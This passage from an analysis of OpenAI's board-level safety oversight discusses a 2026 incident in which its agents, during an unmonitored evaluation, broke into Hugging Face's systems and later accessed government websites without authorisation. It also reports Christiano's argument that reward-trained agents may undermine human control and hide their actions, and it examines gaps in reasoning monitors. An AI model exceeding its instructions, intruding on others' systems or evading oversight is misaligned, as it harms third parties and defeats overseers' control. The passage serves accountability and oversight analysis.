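OpenAI has accepted much of this criticism. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted the decision on 27 June not to stop the evaluation. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed or reportedly had cases of their models getting into other organisations' systems that summer. Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI's case was the most serious, partly because the company caught it early but failed to fix it.

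### The committee's part in the investigation

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly involved the committee. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was introducing strict controls on its infrastructure, which would slow its research, and was "regularly briefing" the committee on the controls and their impact. Three days later, a spokesperson said the company was conducting its review with outside advisers and "with oversight from" the committee (Forlini, 2026). On 28 July, OpenAI said it would take the finished review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

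These statements show that the committee received information, but "oversight" could mean anything from listening to a weekly call to choosing the investigators. OpenAI's description of the briefings suggests that managers had already chosen the controls and were reporting on them. That is reasonable in an emergency, when waiting for a committee would be dangerous. The committee's more important task would be to decide later whether the explanation was complete.

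OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Near the end, the company wrote that the investigation and the repairs had been "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes", and named the Safety Advisory Group and the committee. It did not report any findings by the committee or changes the committee had required. The shorter account OpenAI published the same day did not mention the committee.

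OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety research organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited their analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. That period was a sensible choice for studying how the agents cooperated but a poor one for studying the company's management, because it excluded the warnings in May and June, the decision not to stop the evaluation and nearly everything that happened before the restart.

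OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, which is the right subject to examine. But managers are reviewing a failure of their own organisation. Arguably, a board committee should take over the review or give it to an outside firm that reports to the committee. The committee may have asked for this privately. CNMO科技 reported that, as of 10 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

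### Training and internal testing

The committee could not have prevented the break-in by halting a release, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If the committee examines models closely only when someone proposes to launch them, it will never closely examine one like this.

Formally, the committee oversees model development as well as releases, as OpenAI announced in 2024. Development is harder to oversee because training and internal testing involve many smaller decisions, most of which look routine. A release provides an obvious occasion for oversight, with a finished model, test results and a launch date. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who said after the break-in that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

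Former director Helen Toner made a similar point about the whole industry. According to Forlini, she called for more visibility into "how AI companies are using their own AI internally", not just into their tests before product releases. As a director, she had struggled to get accurate information even about releases, for which OpenAI had a formal review.

The most obvious objection is that part-time directors cannot supervise individual experiments. This is true, and the night-time decision about whether an alert is serious has to belong to staff. But the committee could set the rules under which staff make such decisions. Three of these would have been relevant in July:

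- Which tests must have monitoring. Before the incident OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on the evaluations involved. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A committee that had asked for a list of unmonitored tests could have found this gap without any expertise in hacking.
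- Which incidents staff must report to the committee. Agents taking control of an internal service seems serious enough for a same-day message to the chair, even if nobody yet understands the cause.
- Who may approve a restart. Staff could continue to handle minor interruptions, while the committee reserved the right to approve restarts after a serious breach.

OpenAI has since adopted parts of this for staff, but not for directors. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. OpenAI's published description of these rules lists the security, safety and research teams that must respond, but includes no step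 for telling the committee.

That omission matters because OpenAI made several major decisions about training in the following weeks. After its two-week pause in some frontier training, it held back its largest runs for longer, and on 26 August it wrote that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more safety evidence. On 28 August it restarted a large run. OpenAI said it had put new safety and security requirements in place first, which may well have been true, but it has not said whether the committee saw the evidence or agreed. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

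OpenAI's managers deserve credit for these pauses, which were expensive and which nobody is known to have forced on them. The pauses also show that training can be interrupted, despite the objection that this is impossible in practice. If management can stop a run for two weeks, it could also do so at the committee's request, though it is unclear whether the committee could require it to.

Some training decisions are also hard to undo at release. Not For Private Gain cited a report in The Information that Astra used a technique which made it more capable and cheaper to run, but harder to monitor. OpenAI later confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but did not confirm that the technique was the reason. If the report is right, the best time for the committee to question the trade-off was before OpenAI trained the model. By the release review, the remaining options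 were to accept the problem, add other safeguards or abandon much of the expensive work.

Kolter's interview in November 2025 suggests that his committee was thinking mostly about products. He mentioned the theft of model weights, but his other examples were agents that leak data after reading malicious text, users who seek help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and harm to people's mental health. None of his examples involved a company's own model attacking someone else during a test. But he also said that the committee's subject was "the entire swath of safety and security issues", so he may have chosen examples that readers would recognise.

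Decisions about contracts could also fall outside a review of releases. A contract can create new risks from a model that has already passed its release review, because it changes who uses the model and what for. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had any input into the company's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon.

### Part-time directors without known staff

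All five committee members are part-time directors, and Kolter also runs a university department. In August 2026 the committee, which then had only four members, was apparently supposed to oversee an investigation into a major security incident while OpenAI prepared to release its first Critical model. Overseeing either the investigation or the release would have meant a lot of reading for people with other careers.

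At the trial, Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, as Lopatto and Field reported. He described their teams in some detail, including those that build safeguards, run evaluations, study alignment and investigate misuse. But these people work for the PBC, whose decisions the committee is supposed to check.

There is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. These seem to be the people OpenAI announced in March 2026, who work on grants and general operations. As of September, the nonprofit had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain therefore rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise to give the nonprofit the people and resources it needs.

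The committee's apparent lack of staff was a predictable weakness. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and one of OpenAI's sharper critics, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. The committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, such as outside lawyers or engineers on loan from the company. Those engineers could help it understand a test, but they might be reluctant to contradict the managers who decide their promotions.

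When a lawyer asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that it did not. He said the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this left out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the PBC.

In Taylor's defence, he was asked about research, and it makes sense to keep safety researchers close to the models they study. But the committee needs someone to read the incident logs, check whether the tests support the company's conclusions and tell the members what to ask, even if it doesn't need its own laboratory. Even three or four experienced people reporting to Kolter would make a large difference, and the cost would be trivial for a nonprofit with a stake worth close to $200 billion. Nobody seems to have hired them, perhaps because Taylor thinks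 of safety as the PBC's job and grants as the nonprofit's.

The committee also depends on a safety organisation that has been changing quickly. OpenAI's previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the break-in. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, OpenAI gave the Preparedness team's duties to other groups. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but if the duties did move, the committee had to keep track of who was measuring catastrophic risks in the months when it most needed reliable measurements.

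In October the committee received a letter from three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. If so, the committee was losing one of its few sources of information besides management's briefings.

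### Paul Christiano joins the committee

The committee's most important known change in 2026 came on 9 September, when Paul Christiano joined. He had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He became the committee's second member with deep technical knowledge of AI. He joined six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, so he bears no responsibility for the decision to release it.

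Explaining why he became a director, Christiano wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates, not the output of a model. He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion".

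He argues that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself, and that each improvement could then speed up the next. Within six months of that point, he wrote, there could be more progress in algorithms than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also argues that training agents to get as much reward as possible could lead them to undermine human control and hide what they are doing. He cited the recent incidents as evidence that this danger is no longer just theoretical.

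If Christiano is right, reviewing a model at release may be too late to do much good, because the acceleration he fears would happen inside the company, with AI systems that only its researchers use. A committee that took his argument seriously would want to know how much of OpenAI's research its models were doing, and to have a say in when to slow that work down. Christiano wrote that developers should be willing to slow development as necessary, but he did not say whether the committee could make OpenAI do so.

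*OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the company's first year under the restructuring agreements, suggested that Christiano's appointment looked like a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing supports this, since OpenAI was under pressure over the break-in and also needed another director who served only the nonprofit. But Christiano publicly gives a 15% chance of catastrophe within three years, which makes him a risky choice for public relations. If he resigned in protest, the damage would probably be much greater than any benefit from appointing him. This gives him some influence that doesn't depend on the committee's formal powers, though he can use it only once.

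He will not solve the staffing problem, because he too has other work and can give OpenAI only part of his time. The OpenAI Foundation described him as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. He agreed to recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses some of his help with evaluations.

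Christiano added that outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard because its best-known actions are two delays of unnamed models. It could publish the number of reviews, delays and required changes each year without disclosing anything that would help an attacker.

### The November assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. This could provide a new source of independent evidence and partly make up for the committee's lack of staff, because the assessors know how to test frontier models and do not work for Altman.

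The assessors' value will depend on what they can see. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive, and that many safety researchers thought it fell far short of the promise. The committee would benefit most if the assessors could bring it problems directly, while a model was still in training, without first asking the managers responsible for that model.

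## How can employees take safety concerns to the board?

OpenAI's employees can report a safety concern anonymously to the company's compliance team, which decides whether the Safety and Security Committee should see it. Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to share certain reports with their directors every quarter. Employees can also write to a director themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did that in 2023, says it contributed to his dismissal.

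### What keeps bad news from directors

Part-time directors can't watch the work themselves, and the managers who brief them have little reason to volunteer problems with their own decisions. Employees who went around Altman gave the old board much of its bad news, through Leike's email, the hallway tip about the test in India and Sutskever's memo.

Employees who take safety concerns to the board risk losing their jobs, since American companies can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason. Researchers may also lose equity, which is part of their pay at OpenAI and can be worth far more than their salaries. Confidentiality agreements limit whom employees can ask for advice.

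Employees who report concerns internally can still face retaliation. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites research on corporate retaliation cases brought under federal law, in which more than nine in ten of the whistleblowers had reported internally. Most people probably complain internally first, so this doesn't show that going to a regulator is safer. AIWI also notes that a company's own reporting policy usually gives employees no rights they can enforce in court.

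### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights or research secrets. He first showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of directors, who then pressed management about security. He said human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

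OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the "leak" was a document about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. In July 2024, an OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

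The personnel file is private, so it is hard to say who is right about the dismissal. OpenAI did not address the earlier warning in its denial, though the warning is arguably more important for the board. If human resources did reprimand him for writing to directors, any colleague who heard about it had a good reason not to do the same. The memo seems to have worked, since by his account the directors read it and questioned management.

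### Equity and exit agreements

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose all their vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned (summarised in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*). Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

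These agreements were aimed at public criticism, but they could also keep information from directors. A safety researcher's resignation is an obvious time for a director to ask what is wrong, but a researcher who is unsure what counts as disparagement may say nothing to anyone. *OpenAI Exodus*, a survey of the departures, reports that William Saunders, another member of the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why.

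Altman apologised the day after Vox's report, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that he had signed and that contained such a provision. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but in that case the directors had little chance of noticing the provision either.

According to AIWI, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from theirs, except where the clause was mutual. Anthropic also removed such clauses from its standard agreements.

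### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI. Former employees Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, while four current and two other former employees signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ramana Kumar, who used to work there.

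They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments, which OpenAI has met only in part:

| What the signatories asked for | OpenAI's position under its January 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism about risks, and no loss of vested equity for such criticism | OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement clauses, except mutual ones |
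| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Staff can report anonymously to Compliance and are free to go to regulators, but the policy offers no anonymous line straight to the board |
| A culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets | OpenAI encourages internal debate but gives no general protection for going public |
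| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | Not adopted, apart from some rights under European law |

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The second would have required very little of OpenAI.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the signatories' charges thin, but noted that their agreements with the company might have kept them from saying more. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. Altman was still on the committee at the time.

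In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which forbids companies from impeding reports to it about possible violations of securities law. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and required them to waive their right to government whistleblower rewards (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). OpenAI replied that it had already made important changes to its departure process (Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*). The SEC has not disclosed any action in response. The complaint concerned access to regulators, so its success would not have given staff a better route to the board.

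### Who reads a report today

OpenAI opened its hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and published a version of its Raising Concerns Policy that October. It deserves some credit for publishing the policy. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed several developers, xAI and Anthropic said that their equivalent policies were not public.

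In the current policy, dated 12 January, OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law or intentionally violating OpenAI's safety policies. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm, and one example is "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework". The same breach could therefore be classed as misconduct or as an AI safety concern, depending on whether it was intentional.

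When a report alleges misconduct, Compliance aims to acknowledge it within two business days, assign it to an investigation team after checking for conflicts of interest, and normally give an update within 30 days. It may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious. When a report raises a safety concern, Compliance discusses it with internal experts, then either closes it or sends it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". Safety concerns get no formal investigation and have no published deadline.

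Staff can report concerns anonymously through the Integrity Line, and Compliance can reply without learning who they are. But the directors don't necessarily see these reports, and the policy doesn't guarantee them a list of the reports Compliance has closed.

Some filtering is reasonable, because five part-time directors can't read every complaint from a large company's staff. A bigger problem is that Compliance asks whether "the right decision makers" are acting on enough information. If Altman knew about a danger and decided to accept it, Compliance could conclude that the right person had made an informed decision and close the report, even though the board has the power to reverse such a decision.

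Employees can also reach the committee less formally. OpenAI promised in September 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams, and the policy doesn't forbid employees from writing to a director. It also prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. However, OpenAI (2026) stressed in its summary of the policy that revealing trade secrets is still prohibited, except in legally protected disclosures.

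### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. A safety researcher at OpenAI would probably qualify. An infrastructure engineer who notices a problem might not, and a contractor would not. An older California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking.

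The law protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk generally counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company may not retaliate against the employee for telling the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

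SB 53 also requires the largest developers to offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in a report.

The quarterly sharing is the closest thing OpenAI's directors have to a guaranteed view of staff warnings. Under OpenAI's policy, escalation depends on Compliance finding it appropriate. OpenAI's description of its process for safety concerns mentions neither the quarterly sharing nor the monthly updates, although it may have told covered employees about them separately.

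The law refers to the developer's directors, which at OpenAI presumably means the PBC's board. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, but three of its members also sit on the PBC's board and would receive the reports directly. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, should get them too, because he is entitled to the PBC directors' safety papers. Altman would also receive the reports, except any in which he was accused of wrongdoing.

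In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan bill with broader protections, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports about weak security and substantial dangers to the public even if no law had been broken. It does not appear to have become law. The bill addresses retaliation and would not require companies to pass reports to their boards, so it would do little to help directors directly.

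### Did the channels work in 2026?

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives answered that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security protocols followed.

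The two employees had identified much the same weakness that later mattered, since OpenAI had not run its automated monitors on the evaluations that led to the break-in. No public evidence shows that either employee contacted a director or that the executives passed the warning on. Gary Marcus called for new management in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), and also argued that the board should be liable if it did nothing. That seems fair now that the warning is public, but the directors can't be blamed for ignoring it earlier unless somebody had told them.

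Even Altman may not have been the right person to tell. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report. A company spokesman said that OpenAI took every safety report seriously and had dedicated channels for them. But the executives had received this warning and decided to carry on. SB 53's quarterly sharing covers reports made through the anonymous channel, so it probably did not cover an email to the executives.

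Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety employees who then wrote to the committee. Forlini (2026) reported their accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak, the technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in, said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it.

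Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

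OpenAI has not published its evidence, and it may have had good grounds for the dismissals. None of the three has publicly said that they were dismissed for contacting a director, so the case doesn't directly test the reporting channels, but it could still discourage people from using them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, everyone had to guess what was allowed. They addressed their letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. The committee has not publicly replied. It can investigate by requesting records that outsiders can't see, and it has an interest in knowing whether its sources are being punished.

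David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, quit the same week. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In a 3 October essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that the stakes of its failures were growing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He wanted AI companies to take the kind of precautions used at nuclear plants. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

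Robinson also wrote that he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, so he knew the board's formal powers well. He still concluded, according to a Chinese translation of his essay, that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company. He evidently didn't think every director was complacent, because he quoted Christiano's warning about losing control of AI. It is unclear whether he had gone to the committee first. If he hadn't, that would be a bad sign, because the committee depends on people like him to raise concerns.

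Staff have been more willing to speak as a group than individually. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Retaliating against hundreds of people at once would be difficult, as the old board found in November 2023. But directors can learn from a petition only that many employees are worried, and they still need details of specific problems, such as which test lacks a monitor.

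### One report from an engineer to the committee

Suppose that in December 2026 a safety engineer finds that her team is running hacking tests on a new model without the monitoring that OpenAI now requires. Her manager knows but wants to finish the tests before a launch in three weeks.

Suppose an employee raises a safety concern with her manager first, as the policy recommends, and he tells her that senior people have accepted the risk. She then writes anonymously to the Integrity Line. If she describes an intentional breach of a safety policy, Compliance should treat it as misconduct and acknowledge her report within two business days. If she writes only that the tests look dangerous, her report will probably be classed as a safety concern, which has no deadline. She should therefore name the rule and say that her manager knows he is breaking it.

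Compliance asks the company's experts about the tests. Only a few people knew that the monitoring was off, so the employee's manager may guess who complained even though the hotline protects her identity. Compliance can send her report to the committee that day if it decides the matter is serious, or close the case if it decides the right executives have already considered the risk.

She is probably a covered employee under SB 53. If her report describes a violation of the law or a danger that meets its standard, OpenAI must share it with the PBC's directors in the next quarterly batch of reports, which could come after the launch. She could also call the California Attorney General's hotline, which OpenAI mentions in its policy, without telling the company.

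An employee's quickest route to the committee is to email Kolter. He would then know who she is, and SB 53 may not protect the message, because it is unclear whether a director of the nonprofit counts as someone with authority over her. OpenAI's policy should protect her if she writes in good faith, though Aschenbrenner's experience gives her some reason to doubt it. Sending test logs from a private account is risky, because the policy treats taking documents outside the company's systems as theft unless the law protects it. It is safer to tell Kolter which logs to request. The restructuring agreements give the nonprofit reasonable access to the PBC's research and staff, so he can ask for the monitoring records of every current test without mentioning her.

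## Who can make the board keep its safety promises?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the only outsiders with broad power to enforce OpenAI's promises about its board. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, but its claims do not seem to depend on those promises. The nonprofit can enforce its contract with the PBC, but nine of its eleven directors would be suing a company they help to run. Employees, users and donors have almost no way to sue over the mission.

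### Six kinds of promise

OpenAI's promises take six legal forms, and some powers appear in more than one of them.

| Form | Example | Who can enforce it | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The reversal right in the Preparedness Framework | The board; a consumer protection agency if the policy misled the public | A change of course; penalties for deception |
| Board resolution | The written consent of September 2024 on the committee's authority | The nonprofit's directors, who can also repeal it | A ruling that somebody acted without authority |
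| Contract | The approval right | The nonprofit | A court order to comply |
| Charter provision | The mission-only rule | The nonprofit, and possibly other PBC stockholders | An order blocking a decision, or damages paid to the company |
| Agreement with a state | The restructuring agreements | The attorney general concerned | A court order to comply |
| Statute | California's SB 53 | The California Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |

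The legal form of a promise matters most if OpenAI wants to withdraw it. The board's right to reverse decisions appears only in a company policy, which OpenAI can amend without outside approval. The committee's power to halt a release is better protected because it is in a memorandum with California that neither party can end alone.

A policy still has some legal force, because a government agency can sue a company for deception if the company tells the public that it follows certain safety rules and then doesn't. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, in October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, as part of a consumer protection investigation.

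None of the six can be relied on to act quickly. A judge can issue an injunction within days, but someone with the right to sue has to learn of the breach first. If Altman released a model against the committee's wishes, the committee would know immediately, but the attorneys general might have to learn of it from a director, a whistleblower or the press, because California's memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to report such a dispute.

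### What California can demand

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that his office had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". The memorandum gives his office several ways to check whether it is.

Under paragraph 18, senior members of the PBC must be available to meet the office every quarter, or more often if needed. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Before these meetings, OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission.

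This schedule of meetings does not include the Safety and Security Committee. California can presumably ask to speak to the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse. But at the regular meetings, the state's lawyers mostly hear about safety from managers, as the old board did.

The 21-day notice rule covers changes to the mission and the Class N stock, a change of control of the PBC, and a move of either headquarters out of the state. A notice that leaves out material facts doesn't count as filed, so it doesn't start the 21 days. The attorney general may hire experts to review the change and charge their reasonable costs to the nonprofit.

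This arrangement is sensible for a merger, but it doesn't cover models. If California wanted engineers to examine the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, the memorandum would not require the nonprofit to pay for them. The 21-day notice period also doesn't give a state a veto. A state that still objects when the period ends has to persuade OpenAI or sue.

Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fines, so the most likely remedy is an order requiring OpenAI to keep its promises. California agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and it reserved all its rights. If OpenAI had misled it, the state could presumably also challenge the restructuring itself, though a judge would be reluctant to undo a deal after investors had relied on it.

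A more practical difficulty is that only the California Attorney General and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum. If the PBC ignored an order from the committee to halt a release, the nonprofit would be the injured party, but California would have to sue it under the memorandum. The state might have to ask a court to make the nonprofit enforce its contract with its own company. California also has general powers over charities that don't depend on the memorandum, so it would probably find a way to intervene, but the model might have been on the market for months by then.

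Delaware's attorney general can act separately on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Having two enforcers helps, since one may act if the other loses interest. But both are elected officials with many other duties, and their successors may care less about OpenAI.

### What the public cannot check

Because the approval-right contract and the written consent are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is complying with either. Critics who suspect a breach can write to the attorneys general, but they can't cite the term they think OpenAI violated.

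The secrecy doesn't seem necessary. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI could clarify the scope of the committee's rights by disclosing the relevant contract language, which would presumably reveal nothing about how its models work. The memorandum has no confidentiality clause that would stop California from publishing its copy, though the law might.

The PBC's annual report could fill part of the gap. Paragraph 17 requires "fully public reports at least annually" on the PBC's progress towards the mission. This is stricter than Delaware's default rule, which requires a public benefit corporation to provide a statement on its public benefit only to its stockholders, and only every two years.

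As of early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring closed, OpenAI does not appear to have published the first report. Not For Private Gain had expected it around the anniversary in late October. Whether it is late depends on how one reads "annually". OpenAI could argue that the first report should cover all of 2026 and so can't appear until 2027. That would be a weak excuse for keeping the public waiting after a year with a major security incident, but a court might accept it.

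The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to mention the Safety and Security Committee in the report. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover eight topics, including when the committee had used its authority, what staff and money it had, how managers told it about safety incidents, and how directors dealt with their duties to both boards. It also asked OpenAI to confirm a promise in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The memorandum's wording doesn't require any of this. The PBC writes the report, and the memorandum doesn't provide for an independent audit.

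### Musk's lawsuit and who may sue for a charity

American law leaves most lawsuits against charities for straying from their purpose to attorneys general, because charities would spend much of their money on lawyers if anybody could sue. A donor who has simply given money usually cannot sue over how the charity uses it. Donors have a better chance if they can show that the charity made them a specific promise or that they kept some legal interest in the gift.

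Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, had to fit his case into this exception. The first three claims in his *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) were breach of an express contract, of an implied contract and of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. He also argued that his donations had created a charitable trust. The defendants included Altman, Brockman, the nonprofit and many of its subsidiaries.

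In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk sought remedies that would have changed the whole organisation. Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring while the case was pending. In January 2026, Musk's lawyers estimated that OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongfully gained up to $134 billion.

OpenAI countersued in April 2025, calling Musk's offer to buy the organisation's assets a "fake takeover bid" and asking the court to stop him from further unlawful and unfair action (OpenAI, 2025). It argued that his attacks threatened its "ability to govern in service of its mission". Musk owned a competing AI company, which made him an odd choice to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. Such conflicts of interest are one reason the preferred enforcer under the law is a public official.

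The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI in May 2026. One of OpenAI's defences was that Musk had sued too late, which can succeed without a decision on whether the charity kept its promises. The verdict therefore doesn't by itself show that OpenAI's board had served the mission well. A case brought by a state would raise different questions.

The lawsuit helped safety mainly by producing evidence. Without it, the public would probably not have heard Kolter testify about the two delays or Murati about GPT-4 Turbo. But a case that takes two years to reach trial can't help a committee that wants to stop a launch next week. Even an outvoted director might not be able to sue, because Delaware's Supreme Court has ruled that directors of an ordinary company can't sue on its behalf just because they are directors.

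### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

California's attorney general sued the nonprofit and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance law, better known from pollution cases, covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community.

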